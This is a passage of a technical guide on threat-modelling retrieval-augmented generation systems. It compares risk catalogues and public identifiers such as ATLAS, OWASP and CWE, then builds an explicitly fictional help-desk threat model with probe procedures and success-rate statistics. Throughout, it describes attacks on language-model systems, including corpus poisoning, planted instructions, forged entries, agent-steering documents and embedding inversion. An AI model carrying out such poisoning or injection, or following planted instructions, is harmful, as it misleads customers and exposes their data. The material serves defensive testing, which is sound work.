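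### A matrix of risks and mitigations

*Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) has a table with 11 risks in the rows and 13 mitigations in the columns, and a cross wherever a mitigation helps against a risk. An operator worried about embedding inversion, for instance, finds crosses for anonymisation, pseudonymisation, synthetic data, self-hosted models and added noise. The table is much quicker to use than the full catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, which is a graph with 177 entries.

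The refund ticket shows the cost of this simplicity. It fits the rows for knowledge corruption and indirect prompt injection, which have crosses for the same seven mitigations:

- access limits
- stronger system instructions
- input validation
- evaluation
- a distance threshold
- summarisation
- re-ranking

The matrix therefore can't help an operator choose between controls for false claims and controls for planted instructions. A cross also doesn't show how well a mitigation works. For example, the refund ticket would almost certainly pass a distance threshold because it begins with the question.

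Ammann and colleagues ask who uses the system, where it runs and who can change its data, instead of applying a formal filter. Cloud hosting, for example, introduces two risks of disclosing data to outsiders. They consider knowledge corruption irrelevant if only trusted administrators can change the data, which goes too far. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) describes a separate poisoning route for insiders, including well-meaning employees who upload a compromised document. An insider can skip the first five steps of the outsider's attack, such as reconnaissance and finding a way in. Nouyep and colleagues more sensibly mark the risk as reduced when all documents are internal.

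The first row of the matrix covers unknown risks, and the mitigation is to minimise exposure by collecting less data, restricting access and keeping the system simple. Nouyep and colleagues list the same entry as R0 in their catalogue. The entry is a useful reminder, but nobody can write a probe for an unknown risk.

### Missing attack chains

Nouyep and colleagues describe each attack separately but acknowledge that real attackers may combine several. Rule 4 lets a catalogue record a knock-on risk, but not a second attack that the first makes possible. EchoLeak needed a planted e-mail, an instruction that the model followed and an image address that carried the data out. An operator who looked up each part separately might consider all three tolerable.

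Such combinations seem to be common. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, from getting a prompt into the system to achieving the attacker's final aim. They examined 36 studies and incidents and found that at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, according to the abstract, or at least 15, according to the introduction.

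A catalogue could record what each attack requires and what it gives the attacker. For example, extracting text from the help desk's wiki gives an attacker genuine wording to imitate in a poisoned ticket. A program could then search for attacks that provide what another requires, and a person could judge which of the resulting chains are realistic. Listing every combination instead would be impractical, because 38 attacks make 38 × 37 = 1,406 ordered pairs, before counting longer chains.

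### One coder's judgement

One person extracted the catalogue's entries, and Nouyep and colleagues did not measure whether a second person would have made the same choices. In defence of their method, they say that public lists of weaknesses and attack patterns guided the work, that the eight rules have explicit criteria, and that a program checks the constraints.

These safeguards make the catalogue consistent, but its entries could still be wrong. The program would accept indirect prompt injection under either the document surface or the generation surface, since both satisfy the constraint. The rules always produce the same links from the same extracted facts, but extracting those facts involves most of the judgement.

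Other reviews have handled this differently. In the privacy review by Bodea and colleagues, a lead researcher did most of the extraction and discussed the findings with the whole team every week. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack texts and quote the words that supported each label. The first author then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the more detailed techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the model applies the categories as their designer intended, though an outsider might interpret them differently. Nouyep and colleagues could run a similar check by asking two outsiders to classify a few dozen attacks using only the written rules.

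### What researchers publish

The catalogue lists no attacks on the orchestration surface. Nouyep and colleagues say they included the surface so that others could extend the catalogue later. For now, an operator who lets an assistant take actions gets a risk profile that includes this surface but lists no risks for it, which could be dangerously reassuring.

Attacks on this part of a system do exist. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) plants a series of documents that lead an agent from one search to the next until it reaches the attacker's answer. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.3-70B, this succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 8% for PoisonedRAG. The red-team tests in *MIRROR* (2026) include manipulation of the orchestrator. KidnapRAG appeared after Nouyep and colleagues had finished their search in February 2026. Their search may also have missed papers about agents that don't have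 "RAG" in the title, since all six of their arXiv queries looked for it there.

Search terms may also partly explain why the catalogue contains more attack papers than defence papers. Of its 43 publications, 31 are mainly about attacks and 9 about defences, which Nouyep and colleagues describe as a persistent imbalance. Xu and colleagues found nearly as many defence papers as attack papers, but they also searched for words such as "defence", "protection" and "robustness". The six arXiv queries for the catalogue included "attack" and "poisoning" but no word for defence, so the ratio of more than three to one is poor evidence about the field as a whole.

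The catalogue lists no mitigation for five risks: graph poisoning, distracting noise, contradictions between passages, soft advertising, and refusals caused by false safety warnings. Nouyep and colleagues suggest that researchers may consider attacks on answers less novel than poisoning, or that their own selection of papers may be too limited. These gaps don't prove that no defence works. InstructRAG prevented most refusals caused by planted instructions and might also help against false safety warnings, but that would need a separate test.

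Nouyep and colleagues accept that their catalogue can be complete only for documented threats. Broader sources would help. Ammann and colleagues also used blog posts and industry reports, and Bodea and colleagues searched Google and YouTube. Such sources may be less rigorous, but companies often disclose incidents there first. If the help desk discovered a new attack in its own tickets, rule 2 would keep that attack out of the catalogue until somebody published it. A company that maintains a private copy should therefore accept its own incident reports as evidence, and label them so that readers can distinguish them from published research.

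## How to reference attacks by public identifiers

Researchers have called the same attack "corpus poisoning", "knowledge corruption" and "RAG poisoning", and a company may have its own name for it. To avoid confusion, a catalogue entry cites a public identifier, which is a label that an outside organisation has given to a kind of attack, weakness or risk. An engineer at the help-desk company who reads an incident report citing AML.T0070 can then find the matching entry without guessing from the name.

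The same identifier may also work in other databases. AML.T0070 comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, which uses it in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and also in D3FEND, its database of defences. The D3FEND page, *RAG Poisoning*, currently defines the attack but gives no advice, because it doesn't link the attack to any of the files or other objects that D3FEND uses to suggest defences.

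### What each system identifies

| System | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique attackers use against AI systems | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | One of ten ranked risks | LLM01:2025, Prompt Injection |
| CWE | A type of weakness in software | CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity |
| CAPEC | A common pattern of attack on software | CAPEC-66, SQL Injection |
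| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | A class of attack on machine learning | Indirect prompt injection |

MITRE also runs CWE and CAPEC. OWASP is a non-profit community of security practitioners. All five systems describe general kinds of problem, unlike a CVE number such as EchoLeak's, which refers to one flaw in one product.

The identifiers refer to different things. In the help desk's ingestion script, CWE-345 refers to a missing check, whether or not anyone has exploited it, while AML.T0070 refers to an attack technique. An entry for the false refund ticket can cite both. NIST lists indirect prompt injection under several objectives, so a reference to its taxonomy should include the objective.

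CAPEC can connect an attack to a weakness. Nouyep and colleagues mapped corpus poisoning to a CAPEC pattern, and that pattern to CWE-345. Their worked example gives only the CWE number, so a reader can't tell from it which CAPEC pattern links the two. A careful entry would record both the CAPEC and CWE numbers.

### Six ATLAS entries for retrieval systems

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file, version 2026.07, has several entries written for RAG. The table applies six of them to the help desk.

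| Entry | What the attacker does | Help-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0064, Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Finds out which sources the system indexes | Notices that an answer repeats a customer's ticket |
| AML.T0066, Retrieval Content Crafting | Writes content that queries will retrieve and that will influence a user | Drafts a ticket that opens with the refund question |
| AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning | Gets malicious content into the indexed data | Files the ticket |
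| AML.T0071, False RAG Entry Injection | Puts text that looks like a separate document inside an ordinary one | Adds a forged staff notice to the ticket |
| AML.T0082, RAG Credential Harvesting | Uses the model to collect credentials from indexed documents | Asks for a password that somebody left in the wiki |
| AML.T0085.000, RAG Databases | Prompts the system to retrieve data from its corpus | Copies wiki pages by asking many questions |

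AML.T0071 covers the ticket with forged headings, which was hard to classify as either a false claim or an instruction. MITRE notes that the false document gets past data-monitoring tools and that nobody can delete it directly, because the database stores only the real entry that contains it. The attacker may also be able to forge its title, author and creation date. AML.T0069.000 covers an attacker who first discovers which special characters the system uses to separate retrieved text from the user's question.

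ATLAS divides attacks more finely than the catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues, in which finding a source, writing the ticket and filing it would all be parts of corpus poisoning. The finer division makes an attack chain easier to record. For EchoLeak, an entry could cite AML.T0093 for the e-mail, AML.T0051.001 for the injected instruction and AML.T0077 for the image address.

Some ATLAS entries overlap. AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, covers malicious prompts that arrive through e-mail, shared documents or a ticketing system, including one that a RAG system indexes. AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, covers false or malicious content in a knowledge base that an agent reaches through a tool. A ticket that only states a false refund number fits AML.T0070. If it also contains an instruction, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0093 apply too. AML.T0099 doesn't apply to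 either ticket because the help-desk assistant has no tools.

### What "Demonstrated" establishes

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity level, which describes the evidence that it works. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
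- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

All six entries in the table are labelled Demonstrated, which means somebody has made each technique work under fairly realistic conditions. An operator therefore can't reasonably dismiss any of them as working only in a laboratory. The label doesn't include the success rate, the number of passages or questions the attacker needed, or the defences in place. It also doesn't rule out criminal use, since victims may not notice or report an attack.

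One label also covers every variant of a technique. AML.T0070 includes false facts, planted instructions and forged entries. A successful demonstration with planted instructions would justify labelling the whole technique "Demonstrated", but it would be weak evidence that false facts work.

A higher level means more realistic evidence, not a more effective attack. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate comes from an academic experiment, which by itself would support only "Feasible". An operator can still learn more about how often poisoning can succeed from the experiment than from the label.

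The choice of entry can change how strong the evidence appears. Prompt injection in general, AML.T0051, is rated Realized, but its indirect form, AML.T0051.001, is only Demonstrated, so citing the general entry for a planted ticket overstates the evidence. A poisoned knowledge base might fit either AML.T0070 or AML.T0099, depending on whether an agent reaches it through a tool, and AML.T0099 is only Feasible.

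Cunningham (2026) lists a technique maturity filter among MITRE's recent additions to ATLAS. An operator who filtered for only Realized techniques, perhaps to focus on proven threats, would hide all six RAG entries above.

### Why the edition matters

OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so a number can refer to a different risk in each edition.

| Edition | LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
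| First list, 2023 | Excessive Agency | Not listed |
| 2025 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 |
| 2026 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM09 |

If an auditor tells the help desk's developers to "fix LLM08", the developers might limit what the assistant can do, separate customers' data in the vector store, or remove secrets from the system prompt. They need to know the edition to tell which of these the auditor meant. Even the web address of OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* still contains the words "excessive agency".

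OWASP (2026) dates the latest list August 3, 2026. The 2026 row of the table relies on secondary reports. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, puts Hidden Context Exposure at LLM08 and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses at LLM09. The security company Invicti gives the same numbers and adds that the scope of the vector category hasn't changed. But Cyber Security News puts "Vector and Memory Flaws" at LLM07 and Misinformation at LLM08. The first two reports are more credible because they agree and OWASP was involved in one of them, but anyone citing a 2026 number should copy it from the list itself.

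ATLAS identifiers can go out of date even though they aren't based on rank. MISP, a project for sharing threat information, keeps a copy of an older edition that refers to AML.T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets. Version 2026.07 has no AML.T0019 and covers the technique under AML.T0115.000. A reader who looks up the old number will notice that it's missing, whereas one who looks up LLM08 in the wrong OWASP edition will find a plausible but unrelated risk.

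The ATLAS file's entry on using stolen web cookies has the wrong number for the technique of stealing them. It links to AML.T0103, which is Deploy AI Agent, instead of AML.T0113. Including a technique's name along with its number lets readers catch this kind of mistake.

The version is also a better guide than the modification date at the top of the file. That date is May 27, 2026, but some entries were modified on July 31. MITRE revised AML.T0099 that day without changing its number, so two people who cite the same number may have read different definitions.

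Related catalogues also change at different times. Much of ATLAS's structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. According to its *Updates* (2026), MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion category into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. ATLAS 2026.07 still uses the old category and links it to the old ATT&CK identifier.

### How OWASP used incident data

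OWASP based its earlier rankings on practitioners' judgement. On September 2, 2026, OWASP (2026) said the new edition draws on research into thousands of real-world incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, said in the announcement that the team tested the community's expertise against those incidents.

ReversingLabs reports that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Its classifiers identified 6,639 of them (86%) as detailed enough to sort. Invicti says the list is still based mainly on the community vote, with the data used as a check.

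The vote and the incident record sometimes disagreed. Misinformation ranked much higher in the incident record than in the vote. Prompt injection came first overall despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Both kinds of evidence have gaps. Practitioners may vote for the attacks they hear about most, and a company that finds a false refund number in its corpus has little reason to report it to a public vulnerability database.

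The ranking also covers all language model applications, so it's a poor guide to priorities for one RAG system. Excessive Agency ranks third, but the help-desk assistant can't take actions. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses ranks ninth, yet it includes the leaks between customers that a shared index makes possible.

### A crosswalk for four attacks

A crosswalk is a table that matches entries in one system to entries in another. This one uses three grades. A close match describes the attack or its cause, a coarse match also covers much else, and "none" means the nearest entry would be misleading.

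| Attack | ATLAS 2026.07 | OWASP | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus poisoning | AML.T0070: close | LLM08:2025, now LLM09:2026: coarse | CWE-345: coarse |
| Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051.001: close | LLM01 in both editions: coarse | CWE-1427: close |
| Membership inference | None; AML.T0024.000 is about training data | LLM02 in both editions: coarse | CWE-200: coarse |
| Cross-tenant leakage | AML.T0057 and AML.T0085.000: coarse | LLM08:2025, now LLM09:2026: coarse | CWE-200: coarse; CWE-862: close |

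The CWE numbers for the first three attacks come from Nouyep and colleagues. They left the mapping to ATLAS for future work, so the grades in the ATLAS column come from comparing definitions. They also pointed out that the 2025 OWASP list has no CWE numbers. OWASP says the 2026 edition includes mappings to NIST, ATLAS and CWE, and an operator should check any mapping of their own against those.

OWASP's categories are coarse because they describe risks, which can have many causes. The 2025 vector category covers unauthorised access, leaks between tenants, embedding inversion and poisoning. It also includes a chatbot that becomes less empathetic after somebody adds retrieval, which needs no attacker. Its example of data poisoning is a CV with white text telling the model to recommend the candidate, which this crosswalk would also count as indirect prompt injection.

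One attack can also belong to several OWASP categories. Nouyep and colleagues link the main risk from corpus poisoning to three of the 2025 entries: Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The crosswalk lists the last one because OWASP wrote it specifically about RAG systems.

For cross-tenant leakage, AML.T0057 covers sensitive information that a model leaks from connected data sources or from other users. It applies whether the leak came from a clever prompt or from an ordinary question to an index without permission checks. CWE-200 covers the result, the exposure of sensitive information. CWE-862, Missing Authorization, describes the likely cause, so it gives a developer a better idea of what to repair.

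### Membership in a corpus or in training data

ATLAS defines AML.T0024.000, Infer Training Data Membership, as working out whether a data sample was in a model's training set. This doesn't cover documents that a model only retrieves. The definition also mentions attackers who build a substitute model or study the victim's prediction scores, while in the Interrogation Attack, the attacker asks a RAG system ordinary questions about a document.

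The two attacks also need different responses. The help desk can delete a ticket from its index in minutes, but removing the ticket's influence from a trained model may require retraining. If the company cited AML.T0024.000 for a membership attack on its corpus, someone might spend a week investigating the generator's training data.

AML.T0057 is a possible substitute, since a document's presence in the corpus can itself be sensitive. But it's very broad, so a catalogue should mark it as the nearest entry rather than a match. The 2026 OWASP list may fit some cases better. SC Media reports that the list's vector category includes a warning that attackers may infer information about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place.

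CWE-203, Observable Discrepancy, is a better candidate for membership attacks than the number in the crosswalk. It covers systems whose visible behaviour differs in a way that reveals something secret. A membership attack exploits such a difference, because the assistant answers more questions correctly when it has the document. Nouyep and colleagues include CWE-203 among their numbers for inference attacks, but their worked example for membership inference uses only CWE-200.

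### One weakness for fourteen poisoning attacks

CWE-345 is the only weakness listed for 14 of the 16 poisoning attacks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogued. They attribute this to CWE's limited coverage of integrity flaws specific to machine learning.

CWE-345 is also an imperfect match. It covers failures to verify where data came from or whether it is authentic, but a false refund ticket may be authentic, because the customer named on it wrote it. Verifying the customer's identity would help the company trace the fraud later, but it wouldn't show that the telephone number was false.

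The other two CWE numbers that the catalogue uses for poisoning are no better for this ticket. CWE-94 covers code injection, and CWE-1321 covers prototype pollution, a flaw in JavaScript programs. An operator should read a number's definition before copying the number from somebody else's table.

### A model reference

A complete reference has a local identifier, a public identifier with its version, a primary source, an evidence level and the date somebody last checked it. This is how the help desk might reference the false refund ticket.

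| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Local identifier | HD-POISON-01, false refund number planted through the ticket form |
| Public identifiers | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning (ATLAS 2026.07), close; LLM08:2025, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, coarse; CWE-345, coarse |
| Primary source | Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia, *PoisonedRAG*, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025 |
| Evidence level | Technique: Demonstrated, according to MITRE. Cited experiment: academic, 97% success on 100 known questions. This help desk: not tested |
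| Date checked | December 5, 2026 |

The company should never change the local identifier or reuse it for another attack. When a public list renumbers its entries, the company can add the new number beside the old one, so earlier test reports will still make sense.

The primary source for an attack is the work that describes or tests it, since an ATLAS entry or a survey can leave out the conditions under which the attack works. Publication details matter because researchers often revise their papers. PoisonedRAG, for example, first appeared in 2024 and was published at a conference in 2025, so a reader needs to know which version a cited figure comes from.

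The evidence field has three separate parts because each can change independently. MITRE could raise the technique to Realized after an attack on another company, but that would add no new information about the help desk's defences. A successful test on the help desk would change only the last part.

If no public identifier fits, the reference should state that. For membership inference, the ATLAS part could read "none in 2026.07; nearest is AML.T0057". The next person to update the catalogue then knows that somebody looked for an identifier, and can check whether a newer ATLAS edition has added one.

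## A threat model and its probes written out for one system

The threat model below is an illustration. The help-desk company and its probe results are fictional, but the published measurements cited are real.

### Assets, boundaries and exclusions

| Asset | Property | Harm if an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about payments | Integrity | A customer reads card details to a fraudster |
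| Answers about cancelling | Availability | A customer keeps paying for an unwanted subscription |
| Customers' tickets | Confidentiality | A stranger learns an address or reads a complaint |
| Staff-only wiki pages | Confidentiality | A customer obtains a password that somebody left there |

Text enters the corpus through the ticket form and the wiki's edit page, and enters the prompt when the retriever selects it. Data leaves in the assistant's answers and in the prompts sent to the generator's provider. Data also left last year, when the company gave a contractor a copy of the vector store, with all 100,000 vectors but no text, to find out which tickets were about the same problem.

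The document excludes three things and names who deals with each:

- Jailbreaks that users type belong in the threat model for the language model.
- Supplier contracts and administrator controls cover the generator's provider, the vector store's host and the company's own database administrator.
- Wrong or unsafe answers that involve no attacker go into the baseline measurements.

It also records two assumptions. The first is that the assistant should never recommend an outside repair shop, so a ticket that gets it to do so counts as an attack even if its praise of the shop is true. The second is that the chat window doesn't load images from outside servers. Nobody has tested this, so the company lists it as open.

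### Three attackers

| | Anonymous customer | Employee who edits the wiki | Contractor with the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
| Target | Fixed: one payment question, such as "What number do I call about a refund?" | Fixed: "How do I cancel my subscription?" | Aggregate: as many customers' e-mail addresses as possible |
| Access | Adds tickets, asks questions | Reads, adds, changes and deletes wiki pages, asks questions | Reads the copied vectors, adds tickets, asks questions |
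| Knowledge | The embedding model and the likely questions, but not the wiki | The whole wiki and what customers usually ask | The embedding model, but no passage text |
| Budget | Five tickets and a day's work | A few edits, because the wiki logs who made them | One graphics card and no time limit |

The employee works in the team that persuades customers to stay and earns a bonus for each one who does. This person can remove the only page that explains how to cancel, which no outsider could do. The contractor has no time limit because the company can't take the copy back. Better inversion methods may appear next year, when most of the customers' addresses will still be correct.

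The anonymous customer may also want to read other people's tickets. That goal needs its own attacker model, with the same access and budget, because the target, the success criterion and the controls all differ.

Each attacker model comes with a claim that a test could refute. For the first attacker model, the company wants to claim that nobody can change the answer to a payment question by filing five tickets.

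### The published filter, applied

The filter by Nouyep and colleagues, which adjusts a list of 41 risks to six properties of a deployment, gives this result for the help desk:

| Property | Help desk | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of RAG | Text only | Removes R17 (graphs) and R24, R25, R29 and R39 (images and other media) |
| Source of documents | Open | None |
| Network exposure | Public | None |
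| Conversation memory | Off | Removes R16 |
| Location of the language model | Cloud | Marks R2, R6 and R7 as worse |
| Ability to take actions | No | None |

This removes six risks and leaves 35. The cloud-hosted generator worsens three of the 35, including R2, the main risk from data exfiltration, and the other 32 are unmarked.

The second row already requires judgement, because the wiki is internal and the ticket form is open, but the filter accepts only one value. An analyst who thought mainly of the wiki and entered "internal" would mark four poisoning risks as reduced, including R8, the main risk from corpus poisoning, which the ticket form creates. A mixed corpus should therefore get the value of its most exposed source.

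The analyst also has to rank the 32 unmarked risks, because Nouyep and colleagues deliberately left out properties that change only a risk's severity. None of the properties covers who may read which passages, whether the chat window loads images, or whether a copy of the vectors exists outside the company. A threat model that relied on the filter alone would omit the contractor. Four of the 35 risks have no mitigation in the catalogue. An outsider could use one of these, refusals caused by false safety warnings, against the cancellation question, so the company has to find its own control.

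### Four catalogue entries

The entries below use local identifiers and grade each public identifier as a close or coarse match. ATLAS numbers are from version 2026.07.

| | HD-POISON-01 | HD-BLOCK-01 | HD-LEAK-01 | HD-INVERT-01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A ticket states a false payment fact | An edit replaces the cancellation steps with "page under review" | A customer's question retrieves someone else's ticket | A program reconstructs text from copied vectors |
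| Attacker | Customer | Employee | Customer | Contractor |
| Preconditions | The ticket enters the index and outranks genuine passages | No other page gives the steps | No permission check before retrieval | The attacker can run the same embedding model |
| Effect | Wrong answer | No answer | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| Persistence | Until the ticket leaves the index | Until someone restores the page | Until the company adds the check | Permanent |
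| Public identifier | AML.T0070, close | AML.T0070, coarse | CWE-862, close | LLM08:2025, coarse |
| Published evidence | 97% success in the original experiment, 62% in the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues | None for edited pages | Follows from the design | Exact recovery of 92% of short texts |
| Tested here | No | No | No | No |

HD-BLOCK-01 is the hardest to notice because the assistant searches, finds no instructions and truthfully says that it can't help. The most useful control is probably an ordinary one, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to a short list of important pages.

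### From an entry to a probe

A catalogue entry describes an attack in general, so a tester still has to decide what to plant, when to stop and how to remove it afterwards. Ordinary security testing has a format for such details. CISA's *Atomic Red Team* describes a library of small, focused tests in a structured format that programs can run. One such program, atomic-operator, has separate options for checking a test's prerequisites and for cleaning up, both off by default. A RAG tester should always do both, because customers can keep receiving a false telephone number for months if a planted ticket is forgotten.

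AppSec Labs' *RAG and Context Security Testing* lists several prerequisites for a planted-document test: write access to an indexed source, a second account to ask the question, an index the tester can rebuild, and the operator's agreement. The help desk runs its probes on a copy of the whole system, with the same ticket form, ingestion scripts, value of k and generator. The copy contains real tickets, so it needs the same protection as the original.

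**Probe for HD-POISON-01.** The first version gives the attacker only one of the five tickets. The company recently began screening tickets before indexing them, and the copy includes this screen.

*Setup.* The tester picks 50 payment questions from the logs, each about a different fact, and checks that the copy answers all of them correctly. Any false telephone number used in the test belongs to the company, in case somebody calls it.

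*Steps.*

1. Write one ticket with a false answer to the first question, give it a tracking number and submit it through the form.
2. Wait for the ingestion scripts, then check whether the ticket is in the index.
3. Ask the question once from a second account, in a new conversation, and save the retrieved passages and the answer.
4. Restore the index and move to the next question.

The attack succeeds if the answer presents the false fact as the company's own. A person who doesn't know which answers came from a poisoned index judges whether it does.

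*Control condition.* The tester repeats each trial with a harmless ticket of the same length on the same subject. If the harmless ticket also spoils the answer, it probably did so by pushing the right page out of the top five. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses matched content controls in a similar way.

*Stopping rule.* The tester runs all 50 questions regardless of the early results, because letting those results decide when to stop would distort the rate. The only exception is that the tester stops immediately if a planted ticket turns up in the live system.

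*Clean-up.* The tester deletes the copy and the test accounts, then searches the live index for every tracking number.

Restoring the index after each question prevents a passage planted for one question from counting as a hit for another. In the ToxicRAG experiments, Lu and colleagues counted a retrieval hit whenever any planted passage appeared. They note that a stricter measure would need an identifier linking each passage to its target, which is why the help desk's tickets carry tracking numbers.

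**Probe for HD-LEAK-01.** This probe uses invented customers, so a success doesn't expose anyone.

*Setup.* The tester opens accounts A and B as two unrelated customers.

*Steps.*

1. From account A, file a ticket that mentions an invented product and an invented address.
2. Confirm that the ticket is in the index.
3. From account B, ask an ordinary question about the invented product.
4. Save the retrieved passages and the answer.

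The probe succeeds if A's ticket appears among the passages retrieved for B. This counts even if the answer doesn't mention the ticket, because B is then kept from seeing the address only if the generator leaves it out. The tester records disclosure in the answer separately.

As a control, account A asks the same question and should receive its own ticket. Without this check, a clean result for B might only mean that the retriever can't find the ticket for anybody.

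The tester stops after one confirmed leak or, if there is none, once the probe has covered every route on a written list, including staff wiki pages, attachments, and an answer saved for A that B might receive.

*Clean-up.* The tester deletes both accounts, the ticket and any saved answers.

This probe should succeed on the first attempt against the help desk's present design, because customers share an index and nothing checks permissions. It will be more useful once the company adds a permission check, because the company can then rerun it to see whether a software update has broken the check.

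The two stopping rules differ because one failure is less consistent than the other. A poisoned ticket may work for one question and fail for the next, so the tester needs to measure how often it works. A missing permission check causes a failure every time on the route it affects, so trying five different routes would tell the tester more than asking the same question 50 times.

### Measuring success by stage

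These are the results of the first poisoning probe:

| Stage | Attempts remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tester files the ticket | 50 | |
| Ticket enters the index | 25 | 50% |
| Retriever returns it | 20 | 80% |
| Answer adopts the false fact | 18 | 90% |

The success rate is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%.

A tester who put the tickets straight into the index would bypass the screen and report 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, twice the true figure. A tester who pasted them into the prompt would also bypass retrieval and report 90%.

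Published research often takes such shortcuts. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), earlier tests of prompt injection largely assumed that the planted text was already in the model's context. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this assumption on results for attacks that doctor a product's description so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. They first assumed that the search would find the doctored description, then indexed it and ran the real search. The table gives the share of attempts in which the product reached the top three recommendations, with BM25 as the retriever.

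| Attack | Retrieval assumed | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 41% | 12% |
| TAP, instruction refined by a language model | 57% | 39.5% |
| CORE, written as a review | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| CORE, written as reasoning | 44.5% | 48% |

The fixed instruction made the description less relevant to the shopper's query, and half of the doctored descriptions dropped out of the search results. But the last attack did slightly better in the whole pipeline, because its text tends to repeat the query, which helps it in the search. Skipping a stage therefore usually overstates an attack's success, but can also understate it. These results all come from one product collection and one small model, Qwen3-8B, which was both reranker and generator.

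Splitting documents and reranking passages can matter even more. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding both steps cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o from 88% to 13%. They argue that splitting separates the text that attracts the retriever from the text that gives the false answer, and that rerankers rank passages higher when they answer the question by themselves.

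This result offers little reassurance about the help desk. Nie and colleagues tested pieces of 128 to 512 characters, the smallest of which holds only about 20 words. A system with longer passages would split a short ticket less often or not at all. Nie and colleagues also built an attack that makes each piece persuasive by itself, and it succeeded 92% of the time in the full pipeline.

The company can also use the stage rates to compare controls. If a better screen let through 10% of the planted tickets instead of 50%, the attack's success rate would fall to about 7%. If the generator adopted the false fact in 50% of cases instead of 90%, the success rate would fall only to 20%. Both estimates assume that the other rates stay the same, which may be optimistic because the tickets that get past a strict screen may be the most persuasive ones.

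The 36% applies to an attacker who files one ticket, while the threat model allows five. If each ticket succeeded or failed independently, at least one of five would succeed

1 − 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.89, or 89% of the time.

Five similar tickets will tend to pass or fail the screen together, so the real figure is probably lower. The tester can only find out by running the probe with all five.

### What forty failures establish

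After the first probe, the company adds a small program that recognises payment questions. For these questions, the retriever now returns only wiki pages that the finance team has approved. The tester repeats the probe with five tickets per question and 40 new questions, because the company may have adjusted the program to suit the old ones. None of the 40 attempts succeeds.

This doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 40 independent failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is given by

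(1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 7%. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 7.5% here. If the wiki contains 300 payment facts, a 7% rate would leave about 21 of them open to the attack. The tester would need 59 failures in a row to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

The standard formula for a margin of error fails here because it relies on variation in the results. All 40 results are identical, so it gives a margin of zero. *Position* (2025) advises against such formulas for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

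The calculation also requires 40 independent trials. Asking about refunds 40 times is much easier than preparing 40 questions, but the runs are not independent, because they share the same tickets and competing passages, and usually the same search results. If the official page outranks the planted tickets in one run, it will usually do so in all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation.

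Most cases lie between these extremes. With m runs per question, the variance of the measured rate grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives the approximate number of independent trials they are worth. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The table uses both values to show how much the answer depends on ρ.

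| 40 runs, no success | ρ | Worth about | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, once each | Not needed | 40 trials | 7% |
| 4 questions, 10 times each | 0.037 | 30 trials | 10% |
| 4 questions, 10 times each | 0.74 | 5 trials | 44% |
| 1 question, 40 times | 1 | 1 trial | 95% |

Neither value comes from RAG attacks, and the tester can't estimate ρ from 40 failures because the outcomes don't vary. Qiu takes ρ from earlier results instead. In the maths experiment, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time when 100 problems came from ten templates. Widening the intervals with a ρ estimated from other questions raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for average scores on single attempts.

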